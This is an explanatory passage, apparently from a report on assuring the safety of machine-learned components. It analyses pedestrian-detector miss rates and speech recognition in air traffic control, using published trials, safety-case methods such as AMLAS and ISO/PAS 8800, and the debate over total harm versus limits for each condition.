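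Without labels, the operator might track how many pedestrians the detector reports. If the miss rate in fog doubled with no change in exposure, the detector would report 99,441 of every 100,000 pedestrians instead of 99,641. For a fleet that meets an average of 100,000 pedestrians a week, the weekly count would vary by about 316 through chance alone, so a drop of 200 would not stand out.

Crash statistics are even less sensitive. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that, in Tesla's recent data, cars using FSD travelled between 5.1 and 5.7 million miles per major collision, which Tesla defines as one that deploys an airbag. If 1% of those miles were in poor visibility and the collision rate there rose from the average to ten times the average, a fleet figure of 5.7 million miles per collision would fall to 5.2 million, still within the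 reported range.

Some of the worst crashes may also be missing from such figures. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system, which has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. An operator using these reports to detect a problem in fog would need to know which crashes were missing and what the visibility was in the others.

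Labelling a sample from each condition is slower but more reliable. The operator of the illustrative detector would need about 2,900 labelled pedestrians in fog at night from before the update, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that condition's miss rate from 20% to 23%. Sampling at random across all conditions would take about 290,000 pedestrians from each period to get that many in fog at night.

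## What changes when the learned component recognises speech?

Air traffic controllers give pilots most of their instructions by radio, then enter the same instructions into their display system by hand. Several European projects have tested speech recognition as a way to save them this work. When a speech recogniser fails, it may display a correctly spelled instruction that nobody gave, whereas a pedestrian detector often fails by reporting nothing.

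### From the radio call to the radar label

Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, assess systems that work in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the controller's voice into words, such as "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred".
2. Software extracts a command in a fixed format, here DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL. DLH27V is the callsign, which identifies the flight, and flight level 200 is a height of about 20,000 feet.
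3. The display highlights the aircraft or enters the value 200 in its label on the radar screen.

European air traffic organisations have agreed on the command format. It now has more than 120 types of command, according to *Multimodal Human Machine Interaction Technologies at Controller Working Positions* (Ohneiser, 2026).

Many recognition errors do not affect the second step, in which software extracts commands from the transcript. Helmke and Ohneiser (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, reprint a study of apron controllers at Frankfurt airport, who direct aircraft on the ground around the terminals. In its worked example, the recogniser writes "four to two" for "four two two" and "air frans" for "air france", but the software still extracts the right commands. The software relies partly on a list of the flights the controller is likely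 to address. With the list, the Frankfurt system recognised 97.4% of callsigns and got 1.3% wrong. Without it, the figures were 81.1% and 9.6%.

The list also makes the remaining errors harder to notice, because a wrong callsign from the list belongs to a real aircraft nearby.

If the controller clears an aircraft to flight level 120 and the label shows 110, the aircraft will still descend to 120, because the pilot heard the original instruction. But the controller may plan other traffic around the wrong height, and any warning software that uses the label may use the wrong height too. If the callsign is wrong, the instruction appears in another aircraft's label. Some systems also highlight the aircraft whose pilot is calling. If they highlight the wrong one, the controller may give it an instruction meant for the caller.

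### Word errors and command errors

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number the speaker said. The formula counts all words equally. Suppose a controller says these 12 words: "lufthansa two seven victor good morning descend flight level one two zero".

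| Part that the recogniser got wrong (illustrative) | Word errors | Word error rate | Extracted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could warning descend level one two zero" | 3 | 25% | DLH27V DESCEND 120 FL (correct) |
| "good morning descend flight level one one zero" | 1 | 8% | DLH27V DESCEND 110 FL (wrong) |

The transcript with the lower word error rate is the dangerous one, because its single wrong digit makes the displayed height wrong by 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between aircraft.

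Air traffic studies therefore also count commands. A command is correct only if its callsign, type, value, unit and any conditions are correct. If the system extracts an incorrect command, it counts as a command error, and if the system extracts nothing, it counts as a rejection. A command error is usually more serious, because a rejection leaves an empty field that the controller can see.

### The SESAR safety assessment

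Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues carried out their assessment for SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. They identified eight hazards:

- The output arrives too late.
- The system fails to identify the callsign, in a pilot's call or in a controller's (two hazards).
- It identifies the wrong callsign, in a pilot's call or in a controller's (two hazards).
- It misses a command.
- It displays a wrong command, or one that nobody gave.
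- It displays a command for the wrong aircraft.

SESAR's risk scheme limits how often a hazard may occur according to its severity, from 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for accidents to 10⁻³ for significant incidents. It sets no limit for the lowest class, which covers hazards with no immediate effect on safety. Three controllers, along with designers and safety experts, rated the hazards in a workshop and concluded that none had a significant effect on safety, because controllers already cope with missing and wrong label entries and have other tools that monitor aircraft.

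This judgement removed the need for a numerical safety target. The team drew fault trees to find causes, such as a recogniser that mistakes a clearly spoken callsign for another flight's, but the published analysis doesn't assign them probabilities. The accuracy limits are based on what controllers need to do their work, whereas the tolerable error rate for Pai's taxiway signs was calculated from a tolerable accident rate.

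The main test of the requirements took place in late 2022, when 12 Austrian controllers handled simulated traffic approaching Vienna. The word error rate was 3.1%.

| Requirement | Limit | Vienna result |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' commands recognised | More than 85% | 92.5% |
| Controllers' commands wrong | Less than 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Pilots' commands recognised | More than 75% | Controllers' speech only |
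| Pilots' commands wrong | Less than 5% | Controllers' speech only |

The 2.4% error rate covers only the 12,600 commands that appear in radar labels. Over all 17,100 commands, the rate was 2.8%, which is above the limit. Even for the radar-label commands, the measured rate is too close to the limit to be sure that the true rate is below it. If the commands were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.1% to 2.7%, but the true uncertainty is larger because there were only 12 speakers.

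An average error rate of 2.4% could also include a much higher rate for one group of speakers. If 5% of commands came from controllers with an unfamiliar accent, the system could get 20% of those commands wrong and 1.5% of the rest, and still average 2.4%.

One requirement was that recognition rates should not differ significantly between commonly used command types, but it did not cover differences between speakers. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 Contextual Note* (2023) reports that the tests did not meet the corresponding criterion, a difference in error rates of less than 2.5%. The reviewers decided that the limit was too strict to apply to all commands, because a wrong number would be more critical than a failure to recognise a waypoint. That is a good reason to set different limits for different commands, with the strictest for heights and headings, but a weaker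 reason to tolerate large differences in general.

#### Fewer errors or fewer gaps

A separate exercise with two controllers in Madrid used a stricter system, which highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. It highlighted no wrong aircraft, but the designers had expected it to recognise only 50% to 85% of callsigns. The controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for fewer missed ones.

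Their preference is understandable in a tool that saves work, but two controllers in a simulation are poor evidence of how many wrong highlights would be safe. The exercise also showed that the delay depends on where in a call the speaker says the callsign. The display was required to react within one second. It took 0.9 seconds when the callsign came at the end of a call, but up to 3 seconds when it came at the beginning.

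### Apron control at Frankfurt

In the Frankfurt study, 14 apron controllers handled very heavy simulated traffic in summer 2022. Before the trials, the team had planned to sort commands by how dangerous an error would be and ask controllers to confirm the critical ones. To do this, they applied failure mode and effects analysis to the software.

No failure reached an unacceptable level of risk, so the system carried out every plausible command without asking for confirmation. The team explained that apron controllers are not responsible for runways, that aircraft on the apron move slowly, and that the project had no automatic alarms that a wrong entry could set off. None of these reasons would apply to a tower controller who clears aircraft to land. The team added a one-click undo button for the most critical command, which hands an aircraft over to a colleague.

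The system recognised 88.7% of commands during the trials and got 4.3% wrong. It had no signal from the controllers' transmit button, so it estimated from the sound when each call began and ended. Reprocessing the recordings with correctly separated calls raised the command recognition rate to 91.8% and lowered the command error rate to 3.2%. The word error rate fell from 5.0% to 3.1%, so the missing signal accounted for more than a third of the word errors.

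The reprocessed results varied widely between types of command:

| Command type | Number | Recognised | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact another controller | 672 | 98.4% | 0.3% |
| Continue taxiing | 1,102 | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Hold short of a point | 1,837 | 89.3% | 0.8% |
| Taxi along a route | 2,922 | 86.9% | 3.9% |
| Give way to another aircraft | 728 | 69.6% | 10.2% |

Give-way commands made up 5% of the total but about 17% of the errors. Controllers can phrase them in many ways, and the developers had not written rules for every phrasing. This weakness is in the conventional software that interprets the words, so more speech data for the recogniser would not have fixed it.

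### What the human checker catches

In the Vienna trial, recognised values appeared in purple. The controller could accept, correct or reject them, and the system accepted them automatically after ten seconds if the controller did nothing. Controllers corrected only about half of what the system had got wrong or left out. Of 6,400 commands, 219 (3.4%) remained wrong or missing.

Labels were even less reliable without speech recognition. When controllers typed everything themselves, 617 of 6,320 commands were wrong or missing. That is 9.8%, not the 11.6% that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give. Speech recognition also reduced controllers' total clicking time from 12,700 seconds to 405. The team concludes that speech recognition makes control safer, and the label counts support that conclusion for this simulation.

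The 3.4% combines two kinds of error that controllers may not notice equally well. The system left about 5.1% of label commands blank and entered wrong values for 2.4%. The total would be about 3.4% whether controllers overlooked 45% of both kinds, or 30% of the blanks and 80% of the wrong values. In the second case, most of the remaining errors would be plausible but false entries. Typing by hand probably produces more omissions than false entries, so comparing totals could understate the risk of the automatic system.

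Controllers in a simulation also have little reason to correct labels, because the people playing the pilots follow the spoken instruction. The Frankfurt team noticed that controllers left some errors uncorrected for this reason. SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the controller's role in entering commands as changing "from an active role to a monitoring role". People who rarely find an error tend to check less carefully, but neither trial lasted long enough to measure this effect.

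### Checking pilots' readbacks

Pilots have to repeat important instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes. If a controller clears an aircraft to flight level 100 and the pilot repeats "one one zero", the controller should notice and correct it. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which controllers caught 90% of such errors in cruising flight, 63% in airport towers and 50% in radar approach control.

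Speech recognition could provide a second check. The system has to extract a command from each speaker and compare the commands rather than the words, because a pilot may correctly repeat "one one nine decimal eight" as "nineteen eight", or leave out the words "flight level".

The difficulty is that readback errors are rare, so even a small rate of recognition errors produces mostly false alarms. If a share r of readbacks contain an error, the share of alarms that are false is

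false-alarm share = (1 − r) × e / [r × d + (1 − r) × e]

where d is the probability that the system recognises both speakers correctly and e the probability that it gets either of them wrong. Helmke and colleagues assume that r is 2%. They take recognition rates of 92% for controllers and 85% for pilots, so d is 78%, and error rates of 0.6% and 2%, so e is about 2.6%. Among 10,000 readbacks, the system would catch 156 of the 200 real errors but raise about 255 false alarms, or 62% of all alarms. To get the share below 10%, e has to be under about 0.2%.

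A prototype later ran in an Icelandic control centre, where six controllers produced readback errors to test it. According to Ohneiser, it detected 80% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. If that rate is the share of alarms that were false, it depends on how common errors were in the trial. For example, if 10% of readbacks in the trial contained errors, 40% of the same system's alarms would be false in traffic where 2% of readbacks do.

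False alarms could also cluster around certain pilots. Suppose e is 10% for the tenth of pilots whose accents the recogniser handles poorly and 1% for the rest. Just over half of the false alarms would then involve that tenth. Controllers might learn to ignore alarms about those pilots, including the real ones.

### Differences between speakers and radio channels

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues assessed accents, background noise and radio quality only as they happened to occur in their simulations. Other air traffic studies show that these factors matter, but those studies rarely separate their effects.

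Helmke and colleagues measured word error rates on real recordings from three air traffic organisations. They tested a general air traffic recogniser before and after adapting it with six hours of transcribed local speech.

| Organisation | Controllers: before, after | Pilots: before, after | Pilots' rate as a multiple of controllers': before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4%, 9.3% | 30.3%, 17.3% | 1.5, 1.9 |
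| 2 | 13.9%, 8.0% | 31.6%, 23.3% | 2.3, 2.9 |
| 3 | 16.9%, 11.3% | 26.5%, 22.7% | 1.6, 2.0 |

Adaptation helped both pilots and controllers, but it helped controllers more, so the relative gap between them widened at all three organisations. Pilots speak from noisy cockpits over a radio link, have more varied accents and shorten their phrases. The adaptation changed only the recogniser's language model, which predicts likely word sequences. It could not improve how the recogniser handled unfamiliar sounds, which may be why pilots benefited less. In the later Icelandic trial, the average word error rate had improved, but the rate for pilots was still twice that for controllers (10% against 5%).

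The Madrid team's system also recognised fewer callsigns in recordings of real pilots than in simulation. The real crews came from 29 airlines in 18 countries, while the simulation's pilots all had Spanish accents and the sound was clearer. Recognition rates can vary even more between individual speakers. Ohneiser describes a trial of a standard commercial recogniser with four Czech and two Austrian controllers, in which the share of commands recognised ranged from 31% to 82% depending on the controller.

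At Frankfurt the word error rate was 2.6% for women and 3.3% for men. The study reports this difference as highly significant, but its test compared 24 runs by women with 62 by men and treated the runs as independent. Only four women took part, so the difference may reflect those four voices.

The best-known measurement outside aviation comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), in which Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large American companies on interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so it came from how the recognisers handled pronunciation rather than from differences in wording. These rates describe the products of that time, but a lower average in a current product would not show that the gap has closed, as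 the pilots' results illustrate.

### Invented text

Some recognisers also produce sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of aphasia. The tests date from 2023, so the rate may not apply to later versions.

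Whisper predicts each word from both the audio and the words it has already produced. During a pause the audio carries little information, so the preceding words mostly determine the next ones, and the output reads like normal speech.

A reader without the recording therefore sees nothing wrong with invented text, and confidence scores may not help. Once a recogniser has output "descend flight", it can assign "level" a probability close to 1 whatever the microphone picked up, so an invented phrase can have high average confidence. The word error rate also barely changes, since five invented words in a 1,000-word transcript add only half a percentage point.

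Air traffic systems discard text that does not form a command, so an invented greeting would never reach the radar label, but an invented height might. A simple check is to compare the length of the transcript with how long the speaker talked. If the controller held the transmit button for two seconds and the transcript has 20 words, some of them are probably invented.

### Applying coverage, fault trees and monitors to speech

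Coverage is harder to measure for speech than for images because accent is difficult to divide into values, whereas an instrument can measure fog or darkness. Two people with the same first language may sound quite different, and a speaker's accent can become stronger under stress. EU data-protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, so a developer needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to label recordings by ethnicity or speech disorder.

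Testers can use substitutes that are easier to record, such as signal-to-noise ratio, words per second or the airline's home country. The airline is already part of the callsign but is a crude guide to accent, because many airlines employ pilots from several countries. Volunteers who consent to having their accents recorded would give better results for each accent group, though they may speak more carefully than a pilot on a busy frequency.

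Command types are easy to list, and the Frankfurt results show that they are worth testing separately. Tests should also cover differences in phrasing. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) prescribes standard phrases. Helmke and colleagues cite a study in which 85% of controllers said they used them, but fewer than 20% of their calls followed the standard in every detail.

**Fault trees** can represent speech errors in the same way as missed pedestrians, with a separate branch for each accent or noise level. The branch for a wrong label needs an AND gate, because the recogniser must make an error and the controller must miss it. The two events are unlikely to be independent, because on a busy, noisy frequency the recogniser makes more errors and the controller has less time to catch them.

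Predicting likely commands adds a cause of failure unrelated to the voice. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues point out that the recogniser normally cannot recognise a command the software has not predicted. The predictions come partly from past traffic, so they are most likely to fail when a storm or an emergency leads the controller to give an unusual instruction. The assessment limits prediction errors to 10%, again as an average.

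Monitors based on confidence can treat speakers unequally. Under the SESAR requirements, the system must not highlight a callsign if its confidence is below a threshold. If confidence matches accuracy for every group, speakers with an unfamiliar accent will have fewer of their callsigns highlighted, but no larger share of those highlights will be wrong. If the recogniser is overconfident about their speech, a larger share will be wrong as well. Developers can find out which case applies only by comparing confidence with accuracy for each group, which requires labels that are hard to collect.

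Plausibility rules catch contradictions in the recogniser's output. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, the original publication of the Frankfurt study, describes a rule that discards both destinations if one call seems to send an aircraft to two places. In the trial of the commercial recogniser, similar checks reduced the share of wrong commands shown to controllers from about 20% to about 5%. But these checks cannot catch the error if the recogniser outputs flight level 110 instead of 120 and both levels are reasonable.

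Helmke and colleagues suggest running several recognisers and raising a readback alarm only if all of them extract the same commands. This would reduce false alarms, but the recognisers would receive the same noise and may share training data, so their errors would not be independent.

A better check uses information that does not come from the audio. Many aircraft transmit their settings to the ground over a radar link called Mode S. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues propose comparing these data with the radar label. If the label shows 110 and the pilot has selected 120, the system can alert the controller, whatever the speaker's accent or the radio quality. The comparison would also reveal when a pilot has misheard the instruction. It works only for values that the aircraft transmits, and only after the pilot has entered them.

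### Where standards address speech

European regulation requires air traffic organisations to assess the safety of changes to their systems, including the addition of speech recognition. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues classify their application as level 2A under EASA's guidance, meaning that a person and an AI system cooperate. They did not assess the application's trustworthiness as a learned component.

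Existing technical standards cover the voice and radar data that go into a recogniser. SESAR Joint Undertaking found no standard for the output and recommended developing one. In August 2023 the standards body EUROCAE set up a working group on connecting voice communication with air traffic control systems, and Ohneiser reports that the agreed command format is one of its inputs. A common format would let developers compare their systems' command error rates, but it would not set a maximum acceptable rate.

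The general standards for cars and aircraft described earlier set no maximum word or command error rate, either overall or for a particular accent or noise level. A developer would have to write those limits into the component's own requirements. The SESAR limits of 2.5% for controllers and 5% for pilots could be a starting point, but they are averages, and they allow twice the error rate for pilots, whom the system already recognises less well.

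## How are results from different conditions combined into a decision to deploy?

The developer of the illustrative pedestrian detector now has a miss rate for each condition, a fault tree and test results for a monitor. The decision on whether cars may use the detector is usually based on a safety case, which brings these results together in one argument. But a safety case has no built-in rule for weighing a 0.1% miss rate in clear weather against a 20% miss rate in fog at night, so the people who approve the car also have to agree on what is acceptable.

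### Claims, evidence and counter-evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "the detector is acceptably safe in this car". The developer divides it into narrower claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. One narrower claim might be that the detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians in any condition in its ODD. Its miss rates of 0.1% in clear weather and 0.5% on ordinary nights would support this claim, assuming the car never uses the detector in fog at night.

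Counter-evidence is any finding that casts doubt on a claim or an assumption. For example, if driving logs show that the car spends 1% of its time in fog at night, the assumption is false and the claim fails, although both test results are still correct.

Whether a result counts as counter-evidence depends on the wording of the claim. If the developer had claimed only that the average miss rate is below 0.5%, the 20% rate in fog would not contradict it, because the average is 0.36%.

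### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a template argument that the team fills in. A weakness in fog could appear at every stage:

1. **Scoping.** The team works out which of the car's safety requirements the component has to help meet, and describes the operating environment. Fog at night is either in that description or excluded from it. The acceptable level of risk comes from outside AMLAS, for example from a regulator.
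2. **Safety requirements.** The team writes requirements for performance and for robustness. One example is to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and another is to perform as required across a defined range of lighting. A limit on misses in fog belongs here. Expert review or simulation has to show that a detector within the limit would make the car safe enough.
3. **Data.** The team checks whether its datasets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In one example, 43 types of road sign, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of occlusion give 16,856 combinations. The team would record a shortage of foggy images here, then collect more or justify the gap.
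4. **Model learning.** Developers test candidate models on data they did not use for training. If images with bright sunlight fail more often than others, as in one example, the team may go back and collect more of them.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers use data that the developers have never seen, with an emphasis on difficult conditions. To close the claim about fog, they need enough independent foggy encounters to support the limit from stage 2.
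6. **Deployment.** The team tests the component in the whole system and lists the errors it expects in an "erroneous behaviour log". For a known weakness in fog, the evidence has to show that the car recognises fog and responds safely.

The last stage can rest on an unstated assumption that errors are independent. In one example, a pedestrian detector has to reach 80% accuracy, and the system compensates for errors in single images by taking the majority result from several consecutive frames. As with Pai's taxiway signs, taking the majority helps much less if the same fog spoils every frame.

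Some of the suggested evidence is also weak. Hawkins and colleagues list DeepXplore, which measures neuron coverage, among their examples of verification evidence, but a detector can reach high neuron coverage without being tested in fog.

### BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a similar process for a camera-based detector of British road signs. He starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives from it a requirement to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors in position.

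He then combines all three in a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector has to reach this across four levels of rain, four of fog, four settings for glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This prevents good results in clear weather from offsetting bad ones in fog. But within each condition, fewer missed signs can still offset more false detections, and vice versa, so the developer has to justify that trade-off separately.

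The listed levels give 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, which is too few to show every class in every combination. The images come from German roads, and too few of them show heavy rain. The developer adds synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The claim about heavy rain therefore depends partly on how realistic the generated rain is.

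In verification, the chosen model reaches the required score up to a haze setting of 0.5. The claim that it does so in denser fog remains open. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to tell the team responsible for the larger system about any part of the input space where the requirements do not hold. Hawkins suggests that the two teams might then agree on more data, a design change, or a limit on the fog in which the car may operate. To set such a limit, someone would first have to convert the haze setting into a visibility in metres that the car can measure. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, which the developer can show only by testing people in equivalent fog.

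### A complete published case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator, together with its code and data. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution filter then checks the same image, and the car brakes only if the filter accepts the image.

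The ODD is deliberately limited to clear daytime weather on a rural road, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case required 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, including a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres. Its miss rate there was 3.2%.

The network alone produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%. The filter reduced this to 0.015%, but it also rejected many correct detections. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where the extra misses occurred. It covers all distances, and its last row overlaps with the others.

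| Pedestrians in verification images | Missed without filter | Missed with filter | Miss rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Women | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |
| Partly hidden | 165 | 226 | 22% |

Men account for 92% of the extra misses, all of which were within 50 metres, where the car has least time to brake. If men and women appeared equally often at that range, the system missed between 8% and 9% of the men, which is above the 7% limit. It also exceeds the limit for people who are partly hidden. Borg and colleagues applied the limits separately to children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and children passed. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. But the system's robustness requirements include identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the result for men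 is evidence that it does not meet that requirement.

The cause may be clothing rather than sex. The team divided eight simulated figures among three datasets, and the image counts suggest that all the men in the verification set were the same figure.

The system may miss a pedestrian in one image but detect them in the next, so another requirement covers sequences of five images. As written, it allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The system scored 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the limits may be a misprint, but a reviewer would have to find out which is correct before accepting the claim.

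These gaps are visible because Borg and colleagues published results for each group, which few companies do. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case includes no tests at night, in fog or with real cameras.

### Total harm or a limit for each condition?

Suppose a developer has closed every claim except the one about fog. Some people would judge the car by the total harm it is likely to cause. They usually use positive risk balance, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) defines as being safer than a human driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise mainly presented their safety in these terms.

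The main argument for it is that delay can lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting led to more deaths in nearly all the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. But if a car is safer overall, each year of delay also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the victims.

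Koopman and Widen argue that lower total harm is not enough to justify deployment. They imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. People in cars would gain almost all the benefit, while pedestrians, who never agreed to the change, would be in more danger.

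They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include a limit on total risk alongside limits on individual risks and on patterns of harm to particular groups. They point out that NHTSA has not historically excused a dangerous behaviour because the vehicle is safer overall. One recall concerned a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They expect people would still see the risk as unreasonable even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions.

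A supporter of the total-harm view can reply that human driving already distributes risk unevenly, and that pedestrians on dark roads never agreed to that either. Strict limits for every group could block a car that would have made nearly everyone safer. If assessors divide people and conditions finely enough, every system will fail for some group in some condition, or nobody will have enough data to show that it passes.

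The other side replies that total benefit is also hard to prove before deployment. Koopman and Widen stress how hard it is to find a fair human baseline, and the mileage calculations described earlier show how long it takes to measure a death rate. A weakness in fog may be more certain than the total benefit, and a developer who deploys despite that weakness because of the expected benefit is relying on a forecast.

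Judging by the illustrative detector, the two views often lead to the same decision. The table also includes invented miss rates for human drivers (the share of pedestrians they notice too late).

| Condition (illustrative) | Exposure | Detector | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary night | 15% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| All conditions | 100% | 0.36% | 0.42% |

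The detector has fewer total misses, but a limit for each condition would rule it out in fog. If a human drives in fog at night and the detector is used the rest of the time, the average falls to 0.26%, which is better than either alone, and no condition is worse than before. The two criteria conflict only when nobody can tell the bad condition from the good ones, or when the excluded driving would have had its own benefits. Being able to recognise fog therefore matters as much as the choice of criterion.

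### What to do about a condition that fails

The developer has five main options, which can be combined.

| Response | Main cost | What the new evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude fog from the ODD | Lost service, handovers and stops | The car recognises fog in time and responds safely |
| Reduce speed or authority | Slower journeys, more work for the driver | The detector finds people early enough at the new speed |
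| Add another sensor | Hardware and more false alarms | Both channels rarely miss the same person in fog |
| Collect data and retrain | Time, data and repeated tests | The new version meets the limit in every condition |
| Accept the risk openly | Continued harm in fog, legal liability | Who bears the risk and who agreed to it |

**Excluding the condition** is often the quickest option, but it requires a claim about a fog monitor instead of one about the detector. Suppose the car recognises fog 70% of the time and hands over to a human in those cases. The miss rate in fog is then 0.7 × 10% (human) + 0.3 × 20% (detector) = 13%. The overall average, 0.29%, is still better than a human's, but the miss rate in fog is worse. If the limit for fog is human performance, this car cannot meet it unless the monitor catches all fog or the detector improves.

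Koopman and Widen would remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because it allows a developer to disclaim responsibility for whatever happens outside the ODD. A driverless car has to refuse trips it should not start, and it also has to respond safely if, for example, heavy rain arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. Stopping can be dangerous too. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, including some in which the cars blocked emergency crews. Testing one car's emergency stop is not enough, because fog could stop every car in a district at once.

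**Reducing speed** keeps the service running. Braking from 30 km/h takes about a third of the distance it takes from 50 km/h, which leaves the detector more time. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it slows down as it approaches until its cameras can. Slowing down helps when the detector finds a person late. If the detector would miss the person at any distance, the only benefit is that a slower impact is less likely to kill. Reducing authority leaves more decisions to the driver, for example by allowing the system to brake but not to steer, and it works only if the driver is paying attention.

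**Adding a sensor** can improve performance in fog without any change to the detector. In the earlier example, a lidar reduced misses in fog at night from 20% to 2%, if the two channels failed independently in that condition. The developer has to test that assumption and then retest the whole system in clear weather, where the extra sensor may cause unnecessary braking.

**Retraining** is the only one of these responses that aims to fix the weakness in the detector itself, but it can change the miss rate in every condition, so the developer has to re-examine claims it had already settled. Under AMLAS, the team has to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and a retrained model also needs new test and verification results.

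Rerunning stored test images takes little effort, but the results are valid only if the developers have not trained on those images. Suppose a detector misses 200 people in a test with 1,000 foggy encounters, and the team adds those images to the training data. The new detector might find all 200 people and be no better in any other fog. Hawkins and colleagues give this as a reason to hide verification data from developers. The team would need a new set of foggy encounters, and obtaining it is usually the expensive part of retesting. Changes other than retraining can also mean that earlier claims need to be checked again. SMIRK's filter did not change the network, but it raised the miss rate for men from 0.08% to 3.8%.

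**Accepting the risk openly** may be reasonable if a weakness is small, the alternatives would cause more harm, and the people exposed have had a say. For the illustrative detector, the safety case would have to state that the car misses one pedestrian in five in fog at night, twice the human rate in the example. It should also state how many incidents would lead the operator to withdraw the car from fog. UL 4600 supports this kind of follow-up by requiring safety performance indicators and feedback from the road. Pedestrians sign no contract with the operator, so a regulator or city would have to agree on their behalf. Either would seem to have little reason to agree when a human could drive on those nights instead.
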